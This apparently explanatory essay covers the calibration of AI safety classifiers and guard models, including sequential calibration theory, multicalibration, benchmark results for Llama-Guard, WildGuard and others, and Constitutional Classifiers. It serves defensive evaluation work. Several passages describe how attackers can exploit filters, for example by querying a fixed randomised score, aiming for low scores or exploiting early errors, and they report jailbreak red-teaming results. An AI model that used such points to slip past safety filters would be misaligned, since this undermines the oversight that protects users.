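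Their forecaster reduces its calibration error by deliberately giving some slightly wrong scores. Suppose texts scored 0.40 have turned out harmful too often, and the next text has a 0.35 probability of being harmful. Scoring it 0.40 overstates its risk but offsets part of the earlier error. The analysis first assumes that the forecaster is given the true probability, then uses the minimax theorem to remove that assumption. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives a practical algorithm with an error bound below the old T^(2/3) rate, and Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, give the first explicit exponent, 0.66294.

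Dagan and colleagues also prove that no forecaster can get the exponent below 0.54389, even against an opponent who ignores past forecasts. The exponent falls to 0.5 when outcomes have one fixed probability. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) covers the cases in between with an algorithm whose error is about √(JT) when the probability stays constant within each of J stretches of time. The algorithm achieves this without being given the times of the changes in advance. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

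| Situation | Total error grows as | Average error after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed probability | T^0.5 | 0.001 |
| Ten stretches with fixed probabilities | (10T)^0.5 | 0.003 |
| Any opponent, limit for every forecaster | T^0.54389 | 0.002 |
| Any opponent, best explicit guarantee | T^0.66294 | 0.0095 |
| Any opponent, Foster and Vohra's rate | T^(2/3) | 0.010 |

The recent improvements matter more to theorists than to operators, since at a million rounds they lower the guaranteed error bound only from 0.010 to 0.0095. Errors of this size are large for a filter. With 166,210 labels, the number in Redwood's first training set, Hart's bound is just under 0.02, about ten times the threshold Redwood used.

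The theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns the true outcome after every round, an assumption that *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* calls crucial. A weather forecaster can see whether it rained, but the operator of a filter has to pay someone to label each text. In practice, people review the texts that the filter flags or that users report. A harmful text that passes without complaint, as attackers intend, may never get a label. The scores must also change in response to the labels, so the theorem doesn't apply to a frozen classifier.

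Finally, the opponent must not see the current random draw. In Huang and colleagues' version of the game, the opponent may know the probability of each possible forecast but not which one the forecaster has drawn. Gupta and Ramdas point out that the error can stay constant if the opponent also sees the draw. A randomised filter has this weakness if it always returns the same random score for the same text, because an attacker can query it first and then submit only the texts that drew low scores. Drawing a new score after each submission prevents this, because earlier queries then reveal only the odds of each score.

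### What a good record leaves out

A forecaster who satisfies the theorem may still be useless as a filter. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day, and a constant forecast of 50% is as well calibrated as a perfect forecast. Always forecasting the base rate satisfies the theorem if that rate stays the same.

A theorem of Sandroni's, explained by Foster and Vohra (2011) in *Calibration*, limits how well any test can expose such a forecaster. If a test ends after a fixed number of rounds and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass it at least 95% of the time, then someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass it at least 95% of the time, on every possible sequence, by randomising suitably. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones. The proof again uses a minimax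 argument. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could pass at least 95% of the time by announcing the true probabilities, so some random strategy passes at least that often against every opponent.

A good calibration record under attack doesn't show an operator that the classifier recognises harm. The scores may match past frequencies because the system adjusted later scores after each label to offset earlier errors. Foster and Vohra distinguish between forecasts that agree with past outcomes and forecasts that will agree with future ones, and calibration guarantees only agreement with past outcomes.

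The guarantee also allows large errors in the early rounds. An average error of 0.01 over a million outputs is a total error of 10,000. The filter could therefore give its first 10,000 outputs a score of zero when all of them were harmful, and still meet the guarantee if it made almost no errors afterwards. An attacker who needs only one success would get it during those early rounds and could then stop.

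### Calibration on many subsets at once

An operator can apply a stricter test by checking calibration on parts of the traffic as well as on the whole. Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey shows how easily a weak set of checks can miss a pattern. Suppose the outcomes run 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, and the forecast is always 0.5. The forecasts are calibrated overall, on the odd rounds alone and on the even rounds alone. But the outcome after two zeros in a row is always 1, so a check restricted to the rounds that follow two zeros would show an error of 0.5.

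Multicalibration makes this demand for a whole collection of groups. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) credits the modern definition to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in 2018. Let g(x) be 1 if text x belongs to a group and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be the label. The error for that group is

Σ over scores v of | Σ over texts x with score v of g(x) × (y − v) |

and the multicalibration error is the largest such error over all groups in the collection. With "programming" and "medical" in the collection, the single score of 0.03 in the earlier example would have to become about 0.01 for programming answers and 0.05 for medical ones.

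Multicalibration gives some protection against selection. Suppose a generator selects outputs by some visible property, which multiplies the probability of each output x by a factor w(x) of at most n. Dividing w by n gives a weight between 0 and 1, and the definition of multicalibration also works with such weights in place of g. If the collection contains this weight and the average multicalibration error per output is α, then the average calibration error on the selected outputs is at most n × α. For example, if the generator picks the best of 100 samples, then n = 100, and with α = 0.0001 the error is at most 0.01.

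Multicalibration works for the chatbot that submits highly rated answers. If "gets top marks" is one of the groups, the filter scores such answers 4.8% and the others about 0.05%. The chatbot will still submit more harmful answers as it draws more samples, but the scores will rise with them. Deliberate evasion is harder to cover, because the generator selects outputs because they are harmful. If the collection included "harmful" as a group, the classifier would have to score every harmful output close to 1, and an operator who could check membership in that group would already have a perfect filter. Multicalibration protects against selection by properties that the operator named in advance, or by combinations of them that the collection includes.

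The error bound in the best known guarantee for adaptive opponents grows as T^(2/3) × √(log G), where T is the number of labelled rounds and G is the number of groups. Going from ten groups to a million makes the bound only about 2.4 times as large. The guarantee is much weaker for small groups, and a new attack usually begins as one. After a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000. For a group that makes up half of the traffic, this means an average error of at most 0.02, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For a group of 5,000 outputs it guarantees nothing, since the bound would hold even if every one of their scores were completely wrong.

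*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that no algorithm can improve on the exponent of 2/3 when groups may depend on the scores. The proof needs only three groups: cases whose score is well above their true probability, cases whose score is well below it, and cases whose score is about right. These groups remove the advantage of giving wrong scores on purpose. The text with a probability of 0.35 and a score of 0.40 falls in the group of overstated scores, so its error can no longer offset an understatement elsewhere.

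If there are only a few groups and they don't depend on the scores, the operator can instead run a separate forecaster for each combination of group memberships and keep the better rate. But 20 overlapping groups can form up to 1,048,576 combinations, and each forecaster needs its own labels.

### An auditor in the discriminator's place

Choosing the groups is a guess about what the other side will exploit. Dwork and colleagues start from the tests instead, in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) gives a formal definition. A text x comes from the population, together with a label that is either the real one or a simulated one, which is "harmful" with the probability that the classifier's score states. A distinguisher d sees the text and the label and accepts or rejects the pair. The scores pass if

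| P(d accepts with real labels) − P(d accepts with simulated labels) | ≤ ε

for every d in a chosen class.

The setup resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' game, but the classifier that supplies the risk scores takes the generator's place, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish real labels from simulated ones. When Goodfellow's game ends well, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere and the engineer keeps the generator. A good outcome here gives the engineer risk scores that no auditor in the class can refute.

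In the earlier example, programming and medical answers both get a score of 0.03. Suppose an auditor accepts a pair if the answer is medical and the label is "harmful". Half of the answers are medical, so the auditor accepts 2.5% of the pairs with real labels and 1.5% of those with simulated ones. The difference shows that the scores for medical answers are too low. The engineer raises them and repeats the audit until no auditor finds a difference larger than ε.

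*Outcome Indistinguishability* also considers auditors who can query the classifier or read its code. An attacker who has downloaded a guard model has the same access. For auditors who read the code, the class of tests has to grow with the complexity of the classifier. But in every version of the audit, the texts come from one population. If attackers later submit other texts, a passed audit protects the operator only if some auditor in the class could have distinguished those texts from the rest and they were common enough in the audit to make a difference larger than ε.

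Perdomo and Recht show that defensive forecasting achieves a version of this property round by round, even when an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. The number of labels needed again depends on how many properties the tests use. With 100 yes-or-no features of a text, the error for each feature, averaged over all T rounds, is guaranteed to be at most √(100/T). That is 0.01 after a million labels, and getting to 0.001 takes 100 million. If only 1% of the texts have a feature, their scores could still be completely wrong after the first million labels.

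### Scores that change what people write

People can adapt to a classifier without being hostile. A writer whose post gets a high risk score may rephrase it, and a user who sees that the filter allows a certain kind of request may make more requests of that kind. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) named this performative prediction, meaning that a prediction influences the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which a deployed model changes its environment and developers then retrain it on data from the changed environment.

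Repeated recalibration may or may not converge. Suppose a platform gives one kind of post a score s, and the harmful share of those posts becomes 0.30 − 0.5s because a higher score discourages people who post harmful material. At a score of 0, the share is 0.30. If the platform raises the score to 0.30 to match, the share drops to 0.15, and further rounds give 0.225, 0.19 and 0.21, approaching 0.20. A score of 0.20 is calibrated and stays calibrated. If people react more strongly and the share becomes 0.60 − 2s, a score of 0.20 is again calibrated, but the platform will not reach it by recalibrating. A starting score of 0.19 leads to shares of 0.22, 0.16, 0.28, 0.04 and 0.52, each further from 0.20.

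Sometimes no calibrated score exists. Suppose 30% of posts are harmful if the score is below 0.05, and 1% are if it is 0.05 or higher. No score then equals the share of harmful posts it produces. Choosing the score at random doesn't fix this, because people react to the score they see. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) studies such self-negating predictions and requires only that predictions and outcomes agree on a chosen class of tests. If the class contains every bounded test, the prediction has to match the true distribution of outcomes, but smaller classes require less. In this example, the platform could give 2 posts in 15 a score of 0.04 and the rest a score of 0.05. The average score and the harmful share would both be 4.9%, so the scores would pass a test that compares only averages, even though 30% of the posts scored 0.04 and 1% of those scored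 0.05 are harmful.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) aim instead to control risk. In *Performative Risk Control*, they adjust a model repeatedly while its predictions influence outcomes, and prove that a chosen measure of risk stays under control throughout. An operator might care more about that than about matching each score to a frequency, because calibrated scores can accompany a bad result. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that two lines of work reached this conclusion without relying on any particular application. They found that perfectly calibrated predictions are often possible when predictions shape outcomes, but don't guarantee a low risk. For example, two very different labels could both be calibrated on the same forum. If the forum labels its posts "1% risk", honest members stay and 1% of posts are harmful. If it labels them "50% risk", most honest members leave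 and half of the remaining posts are harmful.

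## What the scores of deployed safety classifiers mean

Most guard models are language models that a developer has fine-tuned to judge conversations. The operator puts the user's prompt, and sometimes the chatbot's response, into a template that asks whether the text breaks a list of rules, and the guard model answers "safe" or "unsafe". To choose its answer, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The score uses only two of them:

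score = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

If a classifier's logits are 1.2 for "unsafe" and 4.7 for "safe", a softmax over the two gives a score of 0.03. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) calls this the unsafe probability and lets the operator choose the threshold. Liu and colleagues use the same formula to measure calibration, but leave out commercial moderation services because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities. If fine-tuning minimises log loss, the ideal score for an input is how often such inputs are labelled unsafe in the developer's dataset.

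The score can also depend on things that have nothing to do with harm. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama-Guard a single space as the prompt, it assigned "safe" a probability of 75.5%. When the prompt was only the word "unsafe", that probability fell to 18.2%. They also asked Llama-Guard3 to judge blank responses, which can't be harmful. Its average probability of "safe" was 62.9% when the blank followed a harmless prompt and 16.4% when it followed a harmful one. A guard model that relies on the prompt like this could still be calibrated on data where harmful prompts usually get harmful responses, but it would overstate the risk for a chatbot that refuses most harmful requests.

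### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested six guard models on seven sets of prompts and nine models on four sets of responses. They used a twelfth dataset for attacks. The table gives the average ECE in percent, before and after two attempts at recalibration.

| Guard model | Prompts, raw | Prompts, temperature | Prompts, contextual | Responses, raw | Responses, temperature | Responses, contextual |
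|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
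| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |

The best raw average ECEs are 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). WildGuard's ECE ranges from 4.4% on one set of prompts to 33.8% on another, partly because the datasets differ. Some benchmarks, such as HarmBench's prompt set, contain only harmful requests, so a classifier is calibrated on them only if its score is always 1. A guard model's ECE on such a set mostly reflects how many requests it misses and how confidently it misses them.

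Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number called the temperature. Liu and colleagues fitted this number on XSTest, a small dataset that includes harmless prompts with alarming wording, and then used it on every dataset. Llama-Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest itself, but only from 68.1% to 66.7% on HarmBench's prompts. For response classification, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine models by at most 3.3 points and raised that of MD-Judge.

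Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It measures the model's probabilities for a text without content, such as a space, and divides later probabilities by them. This lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts for every model except WildGuard, but raised it on responses for seven of the nine. WildGuard assigns "safe" a probability of 99.5% for a space, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.995/0.005, or 199, and a score of 0.01 becomes 0.67. Because this pushes almost everything towards "unsafe", WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench's harmful prompts but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which contains both harmful and harmless text.

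The attack dataset contains jailbreaks made with several methods, along with chatbots' responses to them. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. On these prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. The F1 score is 2TP/(2TP + E), where TP is the number of harmful prompts the model flags and E is its total number of errors. At an F1 score of 0.928, E is 0.155 times TP, so at most 13.4% of the predictions can be wrong. Overconfidence can add at most the error rate to the ECE, because a bin's confidence exceeds its accuracy by at most the bin's error rate. If both figures describe the same predictions, at least 21.5 of the 34.9 points must come from underconfidence. A temperature above 1, the usual remedy for overconfidence, would make the underconfidence worse.

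Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the response. For responses to attacks, WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% when the chatbot was Qwen and 37.3% when it was Koala. Llama-Guard, trained on responses from Llama models, had its lowest ECE on Llama2's responses, at 10.5%, and its highest on Solar's, at 49.4%. However, its F1 score on Llama2's responses was 44.4%, its lowest for any of the ten chatbots. An operator who replaces the chatbot therefore has to remeasure the guard model's calibration, even if the guard model and the users stay the same.

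### Measurements from 2026

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested four guard models of the same generation alongside general-purpose language models, using about 200 texts from each of seven benchmarks. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared newer guard models with their own, LLaDA-Guard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard model for images and text. *SafeLens* (2026) tested a fast classifier that screens videos and passes uncertain ones to a slower model.

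| Guard model | ECE | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Aegis, average | 13% | Hu |
| Qwen3Guard | 13.8% | Lek and colleagues |
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | Lek and colleagues |
| Fast video classifier | 5.4% | *SafeLens* |
| Image and text guard that outputs only a label | 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling | *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* |

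The figures come from different datasets, so they don't establish a trend. Developers reported the three lowest for their own models. The figures still show that a guard model can have an ECE well below 10% on its developer's test data.

LLaDA-Guard is the closest of these models to the theory of density ratios. Instead of predicting a label from a text, it estimates how well each label explains the text:

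s(x) = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe)

To compute s, the classifier hides 15% of the text's tokens and measures how well it can fill them in with the label "unsafe" in the input, then with the label "safe". It does this three times and averages the results. By Bayes' rule, the sigmoid of s is the probability that the text is unsafe if both classes are equally common, which Lek and colleagues explicitly assume. They trained the model on 20,000 safe and 20,000 unsafe examples. If one text in 1,000 were unsafe, the operator would have to subtract 6.9 from s before applying the sigmoid. A text with an s of 6.9 would then have an even chance of being unsafe, whereas the uncorrected formula would give it a probability of 0.999.

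Qwen3Guard ranked texts slightly better than LLaDA-Guard but was worse calibrated. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, its ranking score was 89.8 against LLaDA-Guard's 84.5, but its F1 score at a threshold of 0.5 was 68.9 against 77.6. Qwen3Guard's scores mostly separated harmful texts from harmless ones, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for doing so. Lek and colleagues also revealed prompts to the guard models a few words at a time. Other models often jumped from a low score to near certainty when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's score rose more gradually. A sudden jump can be justified, since one phrase can be strong evidence, but it is a calibration error when texts containing the phrase are harmful less often than the new score implies.

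Hu shows why expected calibration error (ECE) should be reported with the rates of both missed harmful texts and false alarms. Of the five general-purpose models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 0.127, but missed 54% of harmful texts. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless texts, and its ECE was 0.030 on harmful texts alone and 0.730 on harmless ones. The guard models had fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful texts, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its rules cover only four types of harm.

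All the general-purpose models were overconfident, and temperature scaling worked well on them. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the texts, and this cut the ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and a temperature of 9 turns a score of 0.9999 into 0.74. Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling barely helped. The difference is probably due largely to the data, since Hu fitted and tested on the same mixture of benchmarks, but the two studies also applied the method to different kinds of model.

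Even this successful repair works only when half of the texts are harmful. Dividing a logit by a temperature never moves a score of 0.5, so it can't correct for a different base rate. Of the general-purpose models, gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest false-alarm rate, 5.7%, and missed 24.9% of harmful texts. If 1,000 of a million texts were harmful, it would flag 751 of those and about 57,000 harmless texts, so only 1.3% of its flags would be correct.

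Scores are also hard to interpret when a guard model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, one such model gave scores of almost exactly 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. When the threshold had to keep false positives to 1%, the model retained only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful texts it catches. The reasoning has probably settled the verdict by the time the model writes "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability of that word measures how clearly the verdict follows from the reasoning. If the model would argue for "unsafe" in 30 of 100 attempts on the same text, each attempt can still end with a score near 0 or 1. An operator could run the model many times and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as a score, but this would take much more computation.

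Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Hu measured an ECE of 0.109 for a version of Llama-3.1-8B that reasons before it decides, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary version. The reasoning version also raised far fewer false alarms, and its training differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning on the score.

Two recent projects train for calibration directly. *UniGuard* (2026) adds a calibration loss to a guard model for several settings, such as judging prompts or the actions of an AI agent. If the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, it decides the case itself. Otherwise, the system asks a person or a stronger model. Without the added loss, a threshold tuned on development data let the model decide far fewer of the test cases, although it did well on those it did decide. With the loss, the threshold transferred better to settings not included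 in training.

*ProbGuard* (2026) estimates the risk of a response from its first few tokens. An intermediate probability has a clear meaning here because the same opening can lead to a harmful or a harmless response. The training target comes from the language model's own distribution of outputs, and the evaluation compares the predicted risk with that target, so a low ECE would mean that the guard model predicts the target well. Whether the score also matches the frequency of harm depends on how accurately the target measures harm and on whether the deployed chatbot behaves like the models that supplied the targets.

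### Systems run by threshold

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, uses classifiers to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original design. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model generates training examples from it. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the response as the chatbot writes it and can stop the response at any token.

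An early version of the classifiers withstood an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, one that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a domain, but it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version covered only chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of the jailbreak attempts in a test set, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone, and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

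For the later version, Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts while staying within limits on false positives, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on one set of ordinary conversations. This procedure uses only the order of the scores, so squaring every score and threshold would leave the system's decisions unchanged. The evaluations measure refusals, blocked attacks and computation used, and the main text reports no test of whether the scores match frequencies of harm.

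A classifier with a fixed threshold can wrongly flag far more harmless text in one population than in another. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Suppose one exchange in 1,000 is harmful in each of three populations and the system catches 95% of the harmful ones. If the false-positive rate is 0.38%, as it might be in general traffic, 20% of flagged exchanges are harmful. That figure falls to 6% at the MMLU rate and 0.4% at the GPQA rate. Correcting for the base rate can't remove these differences, because the share of harmful exchanges is the same in all three populations. The harmless texts differ, and those in GPQA look more like the forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally had lower false-positive rates.

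The training loss for the response classifier also moves its scores away from probabilities. The classifier learns to predict at every token whether the whole response will be harmful, under log loss. Over the course of training, Sharma and colleagues replace the score at each token with the highest score so far, since the system can't take back a decision to stop. Consider an opening that leads to a harmful response half the time, followed by k tokens that make the outcome obvious. If the score of the opening is a, a harmless response keeps at least that score until its end. The expected loss, with the later scores as good as they can be, is

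−½ log a − ½(k + 1) log(1 − a)

which is lowest at a = 1/(k + 2). For k = 8, the best score for the opening is 0.1, although the probability of harm is 0.5. The longer the harmless responses, the lower the score. This makes sense for a system that must not stop a harmless response too soon, but the score then depends on the length of the text that follows.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that deliberately departs from calibration. If half the continuations of a shared opening were harmful, ordinary log loss would push the opening's score to 0.5. That is the correct probability that the whole exchange will be harmful, but they consider it a fault because the opening itself is harmless. Their loss weights each token in proportion to exp(z), where z is the average logit over a window of 16 tokens, so a token with z = −4 gets about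 1/400 of the weight of one with z = 2. Training therefore does very little to make low scores match any frequency, which matters to an operator trying to interpret a score of 0.03.

The final system works in two stages. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activations, monitors every exchange using almost no extra compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier based on a small language model. For these exchanges, the final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Even if both scores were calibrated, the combined score generally wouldn't be. For example, suppose the classes are equally common, both scores are 0.9, and the scores are independent within each class. Multiplying the two odds of 9 to 1 gives the correct odds of 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.99, but averaging the logits gives 0.9.

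In a month-long trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It ran in the background, so these decisions didn't affect users. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% reported in the earlier paper, but their own implementation of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so the new architecture explains little of the difference. Even without labelling, this rate shows that at most 0.05% of queries were false positives, but it gives no information about the harmful exchanges that passed.

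Cunningham and colleagues use "calibrate" to mean choosing a threshold that produces a given refusal rate. They report no expected calibration error, reliability diagram or other test of scores as probabilities. Even the refusal rate at a fixed threshold changed between populations. They set both the earlier design and an intermediate one, which judges each response together with its prompt, to refuse 0.1% of a public set of conversations. In production, the earlier design refused 0.073% and the intermediate one 0.038%.

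The robustness measure is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts by people paid to find them. An attack counts if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The final system had one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, a rate of 0.005 per 1,000, while the earlier design had 13 in 695,000, or 0.019. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 independent attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The attempts weren't independent, because attackers refine their own earlier prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger. The rate also depends on the attackers' skill and effort, and it isn't the probability that an exchange the system lets through is harmful.

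### Guard models trained together with an attacker

The classifiers above train on collections of attacks that developers assemble in advance. Sharma and colleagues also had a language model invent new attacks for the early version, but left them out of the chemical-weapons classifiers. Examples meant to be harmless turned out too similar to the forbidden categories and added noise to the labels, which affects what a score estimates. If 10% of the texts in a group labelled harmless are in fact harmful, a classifier that fits the labels perfectly will understate that group's risk by 10 percentage points.

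Joint training goes further by updating the attacker and the guard model in turn. Lek and colleagues cite one such system as related work, DuoGuard (2025), which uses two-player reinforcement learning to build guard models for several languages. The calibration tests by Lek and colleagues, Hu, and Liu and colleagues all leave out DuoGuard, so they give no evidence on whether joint training helps or harms calibration. As with Redwood's classifiers, even if a guard model fit its training data perfectly, its scores would give frequencies only for the attacks it trained on. A useful test would freeze the guard model after training and measure its scores separately on ordinary traffic and on attacks from an attacker it had not trained against.

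### Confirming that a risk is small

An operator may care less about the ECE than about whether, for example, at most one in 100,000 of the texts a filter lets through is harmful. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding no harmful text in a random sample of n is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so an auditor who finds no harmful text in the sample can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 this way takes about 300,000 labelled texts, none of them harmful.

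The auditor needs more labels if the sample contains any harmful texts. The upper limit is 4.7/n with one harmful text and 6.3/n with two, as in Redwood's estimate of 0.003%, so the same claim would take about 474,000 or 630,000 labels. Labelling errors also add work. A reviewer who wrongly marks one harmless text in 1,000 as harmful would report about 300 false cases in a sample of 300,000, and someone would have to check each of them. A reviewer who overlooks a fifth of harmful texts raises the number of labels required to 375,000. To confirm that a score of 0.00001 is calibrated, the auditor would need this many texts with that exact score.

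A stratified audit labels a larger share of the texts that are most likely to be harmful. Suppose 1% of the texts a filter lets through score just below the threshold and the other 99% score much lower. The auditor labels 30,000 texts from each group and multiplies the group's harmful share by its share of traffic. If 30 of the near-threshold texts are harmful, that group contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the total risk, with an error of about a fifth. But if none of the 30,000 low-scoring texts is harmful, the auditor can only conclude that their harmful share is below one in 10,000. Because that group makes up almost all the traffic, the upper limit on the total risk is about 11 in 100,000.

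To get a lower limit, the auditor has to assume that low-scoring texts are much safer than those near the threshold. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, if the classifier ranks their texts well, but not for attackers, who aim for low scores. To rely less on one ranking, the auditor can also choose texts that a different guard model flags or that users complain about, and keep a random sample of everything else.

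Conformal risk control chooses a threshold with a guarantee on its average error, and it works with any score, calibrated or not. The operator labels n texts and decides on a tolerable risk α, the chance that a new text is harmful and passes. For each threshold t, let k(t) be the number of harmful texts in the sample that score below t and would pass. The operator takes the highest t for which

(k(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

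The extra 1 counts the next text as a failure in advance. This makes the threshold at least as strict as the one the operator would choose if the next text were already in the sample. That threshold would let at most a fraction α of the n + 1 texts fail. Since each of the n + 1 texts is equally likely to be the new one, the chance that the new text fails is at most α.

The argument holds only if the labelled texts and the new text are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, and if a stricter threshold never lets more harm through. A simple filter meets the second condition. For α = 1 in 100,000, the operator needs at least 99,999 labels and a threshold that blocks every harmful text in the sample. This takes fewer than 300,000 labels because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over possible samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that lets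 through more harm than α.

If one text in 1,000 is harmful, those 99,999 labels include only about 100 harmful texts, and the threshold can't be higher than the lowest score among them. If one of them scores near zero, the operator has to block almost everything or accept a larger α. Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to the filter as a whole, so the operator can't use it to work out how often a text with a score of 0.03 is harmful. It also fails when attackers send texts unlike those in the sample.

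Other methods use access to the generator to estimate rare outputs. In importance sampling, an engineer alters the model so that it produces harmful outputs more often, then corrects for the change:

rate = average of h(x) × p(x)/p′(x)

The estimate is the average of h(x)p(x)/p′(x) over outputs x of the altered model, where h(x) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and p′(x) are the probabilities of x under the original and altered models. A language model can compute both probabilities. Suppose the true rate is one in 100,000 and the altered model makes every harmful output 1,000 times as likely. Of 10,000 outputs from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful, and each counts as 1/1,000, so the estimate is one in 100,000, with an error of about 10%. Finding 100 harmful outputs by ordinary sampling would take about 10 million draws.

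Like the physicists' weights, this correction fails for outputs that the altered model never produces. If those account for nine tenths of the harm, the estimate will typically be ten times too low, and nothing in the sample will show the error. If a guard model decides which outputs are harmful, its mistakes also enter the estimate.

Extrapolation instead uses the pattern of risks across prompts. For each of 1,000 test prompts, an engineer could compute the probability of a specified harmful output from the model's token probabilities. Perhaps 100 prompts have a risk above one in a million, 10 above one in 100,000, and one above one in 10,000. If prompts continue to become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in risk, a million prompts should include about one with a risk above 10%. This estimate assumes that the pattern holds for three more tenfold increases, beyond any risk the engineer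 has observed, and that deployed prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. An attacker who finds the one dangerous prompt can send it repeatedly, and more than 10% of the outputs will be harmful, however rare that prompt is among ordinary users.
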